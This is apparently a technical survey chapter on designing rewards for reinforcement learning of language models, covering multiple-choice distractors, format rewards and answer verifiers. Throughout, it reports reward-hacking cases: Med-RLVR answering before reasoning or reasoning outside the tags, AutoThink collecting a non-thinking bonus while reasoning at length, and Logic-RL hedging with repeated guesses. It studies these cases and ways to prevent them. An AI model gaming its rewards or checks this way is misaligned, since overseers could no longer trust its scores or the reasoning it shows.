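Unlike guessing, elimination can work every time. Take the earlier question of how many positive divisors 360 has, with the options 15, 21, 24 and 27. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to 360, and 360 isn't a perfect square, so the number of divisors must be even, and 24 is the only even option. A policy can get this right on every rollout without counting any divisors, and GRPO will reinforce this method even though it is no use when the question has no options.

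If the wrong options are instead 12, 18 and 23, which rollouts gave as answers in the earlier example, the parity argument rules out only 23. A rollout that omits the prime factor 5 gets 12, finds it on the list and receives no reward. In the first set of options, 12 was missing, which could have led the same rollout to go back and look for the mistake, so weak distractors can also help a model catch its errors.

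Models use such clues. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with the options either shown before the model reasons or left out. Models trained to reason were especially good at using the options, for instance by eliminating some or working backward. This is evidence about test-taking rather than training, but it shows that models already behave in ways that a reward could reinforce.

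Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, combine guessing and elimination in one formula. They call a reward *spurious* when the policy picks the right option after flawed reasoning. Given flawed reasoning, the chance of picking it is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is how strongly the policy prefers the right option anyway because the distractors are weak. Multiplying by the chance that the reasoning is flawed gives the overall rate of spurious rewards.

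To illustrate how the two terms trade off with invented numbers, let $\lambda$ be one half. With weak distractors and $s = 0.8$, the chance is 0.525 for four options and still 0.45 for ten. With a strong distractor and $s = 0.1$, it is 0.30 for only two options. The formula doesn't cover the parity argument, which is valid reasoning but teaches the policy little about counting divisors.

To measure spurious rewards, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model, judge the reasoning in sampled responses, and people then verified its judgments. Going from two options to ten cut the rate of spurious rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%, a factor of about 2.5, while the chance that a blind guess succeeds falls by a factor of five. This fits the idea that some of these rewards come from weak distractors rather than chance, although the harder ten-option version of a question may also produce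 more flawed reasoning.

### Training with two to ten options

It would be natural to conclude that trainers should use as many options as possible. Guo and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark in which most questions have ten options. They kept 9,417 of the ten-option questions, made versions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options by removing distractors at random, and set aside 1,413 questions for testing. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version and tested every trained model on all five. (Their variant of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone success among eight gets +1 rather than +2.65, but it still gets seven times the weight of each failure.)

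| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The models generally did best when training and testing used the same number of options. This held for Llama on all five tests and for Qwen2 on three. Guo and colleagues conclude that matching the number of options matters more than the number itself. Some of the evidence is thin, because with 1,413 test questions the standard error of a score is about 1.3 points, and Llama's scores on the ten-option test differ by less than that whether it trained on six, eight or ten options. The clearest result is that training on two options prepares a model badly for ten.

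A run with the larger Qwen2.5-14B shows this more clearly because it includes the untrained model as a baseline. Two-option training added 4.3 points on the two-option test and only 0.3 on the ten-option test. Ten-option training added 1.9 points on the two-option test and 5.3 on the ten-option test.

Part of the reason seems to be the answer letters. When Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over A to J, models trained on two-option questions, where choosing C to J was never rewarded, chose A and B too often. Models trained on ten-option questions spread their choices almost evenly.

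Adding options back to two-option questions helps. The models wrote eight extra distractors for each question, and training on the result raised Llama's ten-option score from 52.4% to 56.1% and Qwen2's from 46.7% to 50.7%. Compared with training on the original ten options, this made up the whole difference for Qwen2 and about 60% of it for Llama. Distractors from a much larger model were no better. If the test format is unknown, training on a mixture of option counts is reasonable, since its average score was within half a point of the best single count for both models.

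### Weak and strong distractors

The next experiment kept the number of options at two and changed only the distractor. Guo and colleagues had a model answer each question eight times and defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. If the model gave four wrong answers and three of them were F, F had a strength of 0.75. They trained with the weakest distractor, the strongest or a random one, and tested on questions with ten options.

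Compared with a random distractor, the weakest one lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points and Qwen2's by 6.8. The strongest one raised the scores by 0.8 and 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from noise. So the experiment is good evidence that very weak distractors hurt, but not that the strongest are better than average ones. Even with the strongest distractor, Llama scored 5.4 points lower than when it was trained with all ten options.

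The harm has at least two possible explanations. Weak distractors may reward flawed reasoning, as the formula suggests, or they may make questions too easy. In the runs with weak distractors, the share of questions on which every rollout was right climbed quickly, so more and more groups gave no learning signal. Responses also became shorter, which fits either explanation, since a policy may drop its reasoning when the reward doesn't depend on it. (The medical model Med-RLVR learned to give the answer outright, but its case belongs with format rewards.) The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

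A distractor's strength also depends on which model it fools. Llama scored 53.2% when its own mistakes determined the strongest distractor and 51.1% when DeepSeek-V3.1's did, which was slightly worse than with a random distractor. A distractor that fools a strong model may be of little use if the policy isn't yet good enough to make the same mistake.

### Writing better distractors

Guo and colleagues based a procedure called iterative distractor curation (IDC) on this measure. First, the model to be trained answers each question several times, and the program drops any distractor the model never picks. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B by default, writes replacements, which are kept only if the first model picks them. Once all the distractor slots are full, each round tests one new candidate against the weakest remaining distractor. After seven rounds, the program keeps the version of the question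 with the most effective distractors, breaking ties by choosing the one the model gets right least often. For about 10,000 questions, this took an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself.

A procedure that looks for options the model tends to pick will sometimes find a second correct answer. Across 5,000 questions, the generator produced 652 candidates that meant the same as the correct answer, affecting 4.4% of questions. One pair was vitamin B1 and thiamine. IDC uses a language model to catch these, with instructions to flag a candidate only if the meaning is completely identical. A distractor that is also correct but isn't a synonym could pass this check, and the policy would lose reward for choosing it.

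The paper's worked example, about a patient with a heart murmur after a heart attack, has the same four options before and after curation, so it doesn't help a reader judge the new distractors.

For the main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and averaged the scores on five medical tests:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
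|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are measured against the untrained models. The gains over training on the original options, the comparison that tests curation, are 1.73 and 2.45 points. The paper reports three repeat runs, but the scores it labels as standard training match those of the untrained models to within about 0.1 point on every test. The repeats therefore seem to confirm that training on curated options beats no training, but not that it beats training on the original options.

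Two further experiments do support curation. With Qwen2.5-14B, self-written distractors beat the original options by 1.2 points on the medical tests. On law questions, the gain averaged 2.7 points over three runs, though the test set had only about 100 questions.

Anyone writing new options can take simpler precautions. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which trains a model on questions about video, has a language model write four options of nearly equal length, with the correct one neither the longest nor the shortest. A second model then tries to answer without seeing the video, and the program discards questions that this second model can confidently solve. The equivalent for a text question would be to show a model the options and hide the question.

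### Rewriting the questions without options

Many trainers prefer to remove the options. Guo and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models whose developers dropped multiple-choice questions or converted them to open ones. *Seed1.5-Thinking* converts multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to eliminate guessing. Akter and colleagues delete the options from questions in MMLU, a four-option academic benchmark.

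*FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite multiple-choice questions from finance exams as open questions. The model can also turn different options into separate questions, which adds training data. Not all of the new questions have a reliable answer, so a further round of filtering checks that each is clear, complete and solvable, with an answer that is easy to compare. The final set has 32,000 questions.

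Some questions don't work without their options. Akter and colleagues discard items such as one that asks in which of the following ways people can file taxes. The filter that Guo and colleagues used for their comparison also rejects questions containing "EXCEPT" or "all of the above", questions that ask for the best description, and questions whose options refer to figures. Without options, many of these have several correct answers or no definite answer.

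Rewriting can fix some of them, but the rewriting model may change the meaning, invent a detail or cut something the answer depends on. To limit this, the rewriting prompt in Guo and colleagues' comparison tells the model to keep every symptom and lab value unchanged.

Conversion also brings back the problems verifiers have with free text. "Giant cell arteritis" and "temporal arteritis" are the same disease, but a rule that compares strings would reject one if the reference answer were the other. Rule-based verifiers often fail this way outside mathematics, as Huang and colleagues' general-science results showed. Akter and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping only open questions with answers of at most ten words, and *Seed1.5-Thinking* uses a language model as the verifier. A trainer who converts a question gets rid of lucky guesses but has to accept more false negatives or use a better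 verifier.

The most direct evidence for conversion comes from Akter and colleagues, who trained on the same data mixture with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the average over seven tests from 55.7% to 56.9%. Slightly more than half of that gain came from two mathematics tests, one of which has only 40 problems. On the other five, which are largely multiple-choice, the average rose by 0.8 points. That gain is small, but those scores should have fallen if training and test formats need to match.

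The effects look larger in their results for single datasets. Training only on MMLU's multiple-choice questions cut the model's score on MATH-500 from 48.3% to 22.0% and on AMC 2023 from 40% to 5%. The format alone can't explain these drops, because training on a different set of multiple-choice questions, which the team generated itself, raised the MATH-500 score to 54.2%.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) also favors conversion. It reports that reinforcement training on multiple-choice questions improved multiple-choice scores but made models worse at answering open questions. If that holds generally, a trainer who tests only on multiple-choice questions won't see the decline.

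Guo and colleagues present their medical results as a case for keeping the options, but the results are stronger evidence for replacing weak distractors with curated ones than for keeping options over removing them. Curated distractors came out ahead on average, but all three kinds of conversion beat the original options for Llama and roughly tied with them for Qwen2. Four of the five tests are also multiple-choice, which by the researchers' own argument favors models trained with options. On PubMedQA, the only short-answer test, curated distractors did better than every conversion for Qwen2 and worse than every conversion for Llama.

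*Seed1.5-Thinking* and *FEVO* add little to this comparison. The FEVO model averaged 85.0% across six finance tests and one mathematics test, but Pang and colleagues combined conversion with additional pretraining, imitation of worked reasoning and other changes, and didn't test conversion separately.

### AlphaMed

In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their AlphaMed models directly on medical multiple-choice questions and got large gains. The models start from Llama-3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Each question gets eight rollouts, and a rollout earns 1 if it ends with the correct letter in a box and 0 otherwise. The 19,178 training questions come from MedQA and from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

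| Model | MedQA | GPQA, medical questions | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 42.7% | 13.0% |
| AlphaMed, 8B | 76.2% | 58.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 55.7% | 21.3% |
| AlphaMed, 70B | 87.5% | 77.5% | 32.6% |

These gains are far larger than those of Guo and colleagues, who started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama and reached 62.1% on MedQA with the original options and 66.1% with curated ones. In an AlphaMed pilot, training on only 1,200 questions brought gains, including 15.5 points on MedQA. The two projects used different settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests the rest of the training recipe can matter much more than curation.

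MedQA may also have strong distractors to begin with. When Liu and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, all five were wrong on 43% of the MedQA training questions. Random guessing among four options would get all five wrong on only 24% of questions. Some of those failures could be due to missing answer boxes, but the model was probably drawn to particular wrong answers, as we would expect if the distractors were strong.

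The choice of questions also mattered. PubMedQA's training questions, which a program generated from research abstracts, were easy to learn and stopped being useful after about 20 steps, as more groups became unanimous. Doubling the sample from 1,200 to 2,400 questions improved the average score by 0.9 points for MedQA and 1.4 for MedMCQA, but not for PubMedQA. Liu and colleagues left PubMedQA out of the final training set.

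AlphaMed shows that lucky guesses don't prevent a letter-matching reward from working. It shows less about what the models learned. All six of its tests are closed-ended, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so either better medical reasoning or better use of the answer options would raise the scores.

### Shuffled options and penalties for wrong answers

Shuffling the options stops a policy from gaining reward by favoring the letter that is most often correct in the answer key. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns writing tasks into two-option questions, with a preferred and a rejected response in random order. The paper doesn't measure the effect of shuffling. Shuffling two options can balance A against B, but it can't fix the neglect of C to J that Guo and colleagues found after two-option training.

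The same project also found that when the policy trained only on two-option questions, the text it wrote after its reasoning stayed very short, presumably because the task required only a boxed letter. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues added a reward model's score on a small set of ordinary prompts, with a weight of 0.1. The combined method beat training with the reward model alone by an average of 3.29 points on seven open-ended benchmarks, so training on choices between options can improve open-ended writing when something else keeps the responses from shrinking.

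Human exams often penalize wrong answers so that guessing is less attractive than leaving a question blank. In GRPO, normalization cancels such a penalty if right and wrong are the only outcomes, as it does with DAPO's −1. *FEVO* uses a different algorithm and gives +2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a response in the wrong format. Its questions are open-ended, but on a question with four options, a blind guess would average −0.625 under those values, which is still much better than the −2 for failing to box an answer. To discourage guessing, the reward would need a third outcome, such as a permitted "I don't know" that scores higher than a guess does on average.

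## Rewards for output format and how models exploit them

A verifier can only check an answer it can find, so trainers often reward the policy for putting its answer in the box. FEVO gives a badly formatted response a reward of −2 for the same reason.

Developers also want the reasoning kept separate from the answer, and many projects use thinking tags like those in *DeepSeek-R1* for this. Because the tags mark where the reasoning is, developers can hide it from users, measure its length or check that it exists.

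A *format reward* rewards the policy for following the required layout. The check is usually a few lines of pattern matching. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.3 for a final answer that the program can find and another 0.2 if the word "Step" or "Therefore" appears anywhere. A policy could get the 0.2 by starting every response with "Therefore". The code also can't parse a box with braces inside it, so a response whose only answer is a boxed LaTeX fraction gets neither the 0.3 nor the reward for being correct.

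### Adding, requiring or penalizing

Let $A$ be 1 for a correct answer and $F$ be 1 for the right layout, and 0 otherwise. The most common design adds the two:

$$R = 0.9\,A + 0.1\,F$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these weights in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* to train models to reason about images. They wanted correctness to count most, with a small incentive to write answers that a program can parse.

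A trainer can instead give no reward unless the output has the required format, by multiplying the answer score by the format score: $R = A \times F$. Verma (2026) recommends this in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training.

The remaining design penalizes bad formatting, as in the medical model Med-RLVR, which received a reward of −1 for a badly formatted output and otherwise 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

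| Response | 0.9A + 0.1F | A × F | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, bad format | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, good format | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | 0 | 0 | −1 |

(The 0.9 assumes that the answer is in its box and only the thinking tags are missing. Without the box, the verifier has nothing to compare.)

Some rewards combine these designs. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains a model to decide when to reason. Its reward multiplies scores for that decision, the reasoning and the answer, then adds a separately weighted format term. If the model skips the reasoning on a hard problem and guesses correctly, the product is zero, but the model still receives the format term.

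### Eight wrong answers, five of them well formatted

A weight of 0.1 looks too small to do much harm. But suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and five have the right layout. With a format weight of $w$, five rollouts get $w$ and three get 0. The mean is $5w/8$ and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{15}/8$, so the advantages are

$$\frac{3w/8}{w\sqrt{15}/8} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{15}} \approx +0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-5w/8}{w\sqrt{15}/8} = \frac{-5}{\sqrt{15}} \approx -1.29$$

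The weight cancels, so GRPO treats this group exactly like one with five correct answers out of eight, and the whole update comes from the format. The penalty design gives the same advantages, while the gate gives all eight rollouts 0, so the group provides no training signal. If all eight answers are correct and three lack the tags, the weighted sum gives those three an advantage of −1.29 each, a heavy penalty for missing tags.

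Two common modifications change this. In GRPO variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages scale with the weight, so with $w = 0.1$ they are only about +0.04 and −0.06. DAPO's filter can also remove the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues use a version that keeps only groups with both correct and incorrect answers, so their policy wouldn't train on this one. A filter based on differences in total reward would keep it.

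The weight does matter once a group contains a correct answer. Suppose one rollout is correct and well formatted, four are wrong and well formatted, and three are wrong and badly formatted:

| Reward | Correct, good format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9A + 0.1F | +2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| A + F (equal weights) | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| A × F | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
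| Penalty | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |

With equal weights, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the update makes four wrong answers more likely because they have tags. The small weight avoids this.

Verma says the dashboard for such a run can show a format reward of 1.0, accuracy of exactly zero and a total reward that has climbed steadily. He says this is among the problems that users of training software report most often, and blames a format reward that the policy can collect without solving anything. That explanation is only partly convincing, because once every rollout has the right layout, the format term adds the same constant to every reward and drops out of the advantages. If the policy still solves nothing, the questions may simply be too hard for it, in which case the gate would also have left accuracy at zero.

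A format reward does harm when the safest way to earn it is to give up a useful behavior. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. A badly written request risked a format error and a reward of zero, while an immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earned the format reward. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped requesting frames, and the researchers removed the format reward.

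### Med-RLVR

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MED-RLVR*, followed one model through a series of such shortcuts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with no instruction training, on 10,178 questions from the original version of MedQA, which has more than four options per question. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between thinking tags and a letter between answer tags, and trained it using PPO with the penalty design above as the reward.

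They divide the training into six stages:

1. The model ignores the tags and writes a short, unstructured answer.
2. It uses the tags but is wordy, going through the options one at a time.
3. It follows the format fully and reasons more concisely. In the example, it dismisses four drugs in a row as "not the best choice for this patient".
4. It states the answer at the start of the thinking section and then explains it. The thinking section becomes much shorter.
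5. It writes step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag, then puts only the name of the chosen option in the thinking section. Responses get longer again.
6. The reasoning moves back inside the tags and is more concise, though some responses still use the earlier tricks.

In stage 5, the format check must have accepted text before the opening tag, or the model would have received −1. Stage 4 is harder to blame on a faulty check, because the tags were in the right places and the letter was correct. The reward did not require the model to reason before deciding.

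Zhang and colleagues penalized early answers, but the model avoided the penalty by wording them differently. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried penalizing wrong answers, but this slightly lowered accuracy and made early answers more common.

They think this happens because multiple-choice questions put the correct answer in the prompt. With so few possible answers, some rollouts name the right one immediately and earn full reward, and training reinforces them. They note that nobody had seen this in mathematics or coding, where a model can rarely name the answer before working it out. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the options. Their version of PPO subtracts a drift penalty at every token, which could also favor short responses. They suggest that a larger base model, or one that has first imitated worked examples, might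 behave better.

The trained model did about as well on MedQA as the same base model trained to imitate the correct answers, and about 8 points better on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The imitation model answered without reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reasoning in stages 4 to 6 contributed.

### Composite penalties

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, go after the behaviors in stages 4 and 5 directly. Their reward is

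$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition doesn't cover correct answers in the wrong format, which the stage 5 model was producing.

For $P_{\text{answer}}$, a small language model turns the whole thinking section into a vector and compares it with the vectors for phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity is the penalty. The penalty can't exceed 1, so a correct response that reveals its answer in the thinking section still gets at least 0.5 before any structural penalty, more than a wrong response that doesn't reveal its answer there. A revealed answer should be harder to detect when several sentences of explanation follow it,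 because the vector represents the whole section. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for putting too many words before the opening tag.

They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two sets. Violations are responses that trigger either detector:

| Model and test | Accuracy, without penalties | Accuracy, with penalties | Violations, without penalties | Violations, with penalties |
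|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, MedQA | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro health | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, MedQA | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro health | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen2.5 and poorly for Llama on unfamiliar questions. Each test had 200 questions, so the accuracy differences could easily be noise.

The larger problem is that the violation rates come from the same detectors used for the penalties. A policy that learned to reword the answers it gave away, as Med-RLVR's did, would look like one that had stopped giving them away. In a further test with several thresholds, violations fell from 13% to 2%, but the answer detector had flagged at most 1% of responses even without the penalties, so nearly all of the improvement came from counting words before the tag. The test is good evidence that a word count can stop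 stage 5, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the penalties can stop stage 4.

### Minimum lengths for the thinking section

Another way to discourage models from skipping their reasoning is to require a minimum length for it. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train models to reason about mathematics in several languages, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for format. A response earns the format point only if its thinking section contains at least 100 characters.

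This length rule is easy to satisfy. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's example of an answer without reasoning is a single sentence saying that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment. The rule would catch this 81-character sentence, but a few more words would make it long enough to pass.

Some format pressure does seem to help. When Wu and colleagues removed the whole format reward, their models often skipped steps, repeated themselves or added irrelevant text, especially in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and in languages such as Thai and Swahili. *Think Twice* (2025), which trains a model to judge other models' responses, also found that without format checks the model skipped its reasoning and gave only a verdict. Neither result isolates the effect of a minimum length.

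A minimum doesn't always lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward paid 3 points for a thinking section of at least three lines, whether or not the answer was correct. The researchers audited the trained policy on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and found an average of 6.13 lines. Correct responses had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51), and more of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). This is decent evidence against the simplest kind of padding. But at least about 90% of responses met the minimum by then, and a reward that nearly every response earns puts little pressure on the policy to do anything. (Rewards and penalties that scale with length raise other problems, which belong with the evidence on response length.)

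### Long reasoning in non-thinking mode

Hybrid reasoning models have the reverse incentive. They can reason at length or answer directly, and trainers often give a correct direct answer a higher reward because it uses less computation. The reward therefore depends on a label for the mode the model used.

Several of these systems label a response as thinking or non-thinking based on how it starts. The prompt ends with an opening thinking tag, and if the model immediately writes the closing tag, the program classifies the response as non-thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a response from a model called AutoThink that gets the bonus for not thinking because it closes the tag at once, even though it then reasons at length. The reasoning includes "Wait" and "Alternatively", after which the model writes the closing tag a second time and gives the correct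 answer, 204.

This was common after AutoThink's first stage of training. On AIME 2024, its non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as its thinking responses, which averaged 11,976.

A cap on the length of non-thinking responses is an obvious fix, but one cap doesn't suit every question. A direct solution to an AIME problem can be longer than a full chain of thought for an easy sum. Gan and colleagues set a separate cap for each question, using the rollouts in which the model did think. They measure the worked solution that follows the closing tag, average its length across those rollouts and double it. If no rollout used thinking mode, the cap is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are then:

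| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Thinking, correct | 1 |
| Thinking, wrong | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the cap, correct | 2 |
| Non-thinking, within the cap, wrong | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the cap | −2 |

With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 995 tokens in non-thinking mode on AIME 2024. It used that mode for only 1.7% of its responses, compared with 22.8% for first-stage AutoThink, so part of the improvement on hard questions comes from using thinking mode more often. On the easier AMC 2023, it used non-thinking mode 29.4% of the time and averaged 859 tokens, which is stronger evidence that the cap works.

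The researchers also found that fewer than 10% of non-thinking responses on every test contained words such as "Wait". The reward did not depend on those words, so the policy had no direct incentive to avoid them, which makes this a better check than Bin Tarek and Beheshti's. Another system, Thinkless, did even better on this check, but only after imitating about two million examples.

### Several answers in one response

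A policy can also hedge by giving more than one answer. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Under its early format rules, the model consistently hacked the reward, including by guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning and by returning to the thinking section after it had already answered. Some responses filled the thinking section with the original question or the words "thinking process here". The paper doesn't report how often each behavior occurred.

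The reward for hedging depends on which boxed answers the verifier checks. Suppose the policy responds to the earlier question about the divisors of 360 by boxing 12, then 18, then 24, which is correct. A verifier that checks only the first box gives a reward of 0, and one that checks only the last gives 1. A verifier that accepts any match also gives 1, so the policy learns to list as many candidates as it can.

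If the grader reads only one box, the policy gains nothing by listing guesses. But whether the grader reads the first or last box affects what the policy learns about correcting itself. Suppose the policy boxes 12, notices the missing factor of 5, and then boxes 24. The correction earns the reward only if the grader reads the last box. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reads the last box, but if there is no box, it reads the first line labeled as an answer. The same correction would earn 1 with boxes and 0 with labels.

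Reading the last number in the text as the answer is riskier. Verma reports an evaluation that cut responses off at 512 tokens, often before the model had reached its answer, and then used whatever number appeared in the text, which made the trained model look broken. With a longer limit and only boxed answers counted, the model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training.

Xie and colleagues settled on the strictest rule, that each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order. This rules out a second answer, even an honest correction. A response earned 1 for correct format or −1 for incorrect format, plus 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one or −2 for one that was missing or unreadable. They call the result "nearly unhackable", but that is hard to judge from a list of hacks they had already found and blocked. Rules about tags also can't stop a single answer that covers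 many values. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that one such answer, "a correct number between 0 and 10", fooled a language model used as the verifier.

### Whether the format needs its own reward

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate format reward. Its model reasons in rounds, starting each new round from a summary it wrote of the last. It earns a reward only if its final answer is correct, and the reward is larger if it needed fewer rounds. If it breaks the format, the rollout ends without a correct final answer and earns nothing. The accuracy reward therefore already enforces the format, so a separate format reward would be redundant. The same is true of *FrameThinker*, where an invalid request ends the attempt. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, suggests that explicit format rewards may be unnecessary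 in some cases and may encourage hacking.

This works only if the policy gets the format right often enough to be rewarded for it. Yan and colleagues ensured this by first training their model to imitate examples in the required format. A base model may not have had such training. Suppose it follows the format 2% of the time and answers correctly in 30% of those cases. If only correct, well-formatted answers are rewarded, each rollout has a 0.6% chance of a reward, and about 95% of groups of eight rollouts will give no signal because none of their answers are rewarded. A separate format reward would give a signal in about 15% of groups instead of 5%, and it would work even on questions the policy can't solve.

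The base model in Med-RLVR at first ignored the tags. Trained with a reward of −1 for a bad layout, it learned the format quickly, without imitating examples and without any tag supplied in the prompt. This shows that a format signal is enough to teach such a model the format, but not that the signal is necessary, because the experiment has no run without the penalty.

Simpler methods can help a model follow the required format. Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening thinking tag, which they found makes the format much easier for a base model to follow. If a model's answers are malformed, Verma suggests briefly training it to imitate a few hundred worked solutions. Penalties alone can fail when a model already tends strongly toward a different format. In *Logic-RL*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the layout, and penalizing some of its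 formatting didn't fully fix this.

Learning the format can also raise test scores without improving reasoning, so *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) includes a baseline model trained only on the format reward.

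## Language models as answer checkers

Even a well-formatted correct answer can go unrewarded if the rules don't recognize it. If the reference is 180 minutes, a rule-based verifier is likely to reject "3 hours". Li and colleagues give the example of HC₂O₄⁻, which a policy could also write as HOOC–COO⁻, a longer formula for the same ion. A programmer could add a rule for each case, but the next dataset would need more, and rules can't cover every way of wording an answer.

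A language model can often match such answers without a special rule. Huang and colleagues gave a small reasoning model only 45° and π/4, the pair from earlier that the rules failed to match, and the model converted degrees to radians and accepted the answer.

### Verdicts and scores

The easiest option is to prompt a general-purpose model. The trainer puts the reference answer and the policy's answer into a prompt, with or without the question, and asks for 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise.

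Other developers fine-tune a model to give verdicts. Huang and colleagues built one, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, from a small DeepSeek reasoning model. GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 questions, the small model wrote several verdicts on each response, and the team fine-tuned it on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. This verifier and another, general-verifier, reason before giving a verdict. The xVerify models, which range from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, output the verdict directly.

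A reward model outputs a number instead, and it scores a response without seeing the reference answer. To get a verdict, the trainer has to choose a cutoff. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared one such model, AceMath-7B-RM, with rules and with general-verifier on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, the test of hard-to-check answers from the TinyV project:

| Verifier | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Accuracy |
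|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, verl's module | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Math-Verify, library functions | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| AceMath, cutoff 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| AceMath, cutoff 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The most accurate verifier here is a set of rules, even though Xu and colleagues designed the test to be hard for rules. As in Xin's audit, the library's configuration makes a large difference, so it is worth checking the rules' setup before adding a model.

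### Accuracy on fixed sets of responses

VerifyBench, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, has 3,989 responses from a single reasoning model, QwQ-32B, each labeled correct or incorrect by human experts. Since 55% are incorrect, a verifier that rejected everything would score 55%. The results below are for verifiers that read the whole response. The top three could output only eight tokens, while the bottom three could write up to 4,000.

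| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 9B | 83.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 79.6% | 94.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 81.0% | 85.6% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 85.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 76.2% | 80.7% | 77.9% | 88.8% | 81.9% |
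| general-verifier | 68.8% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 94.3% | 79.0% |

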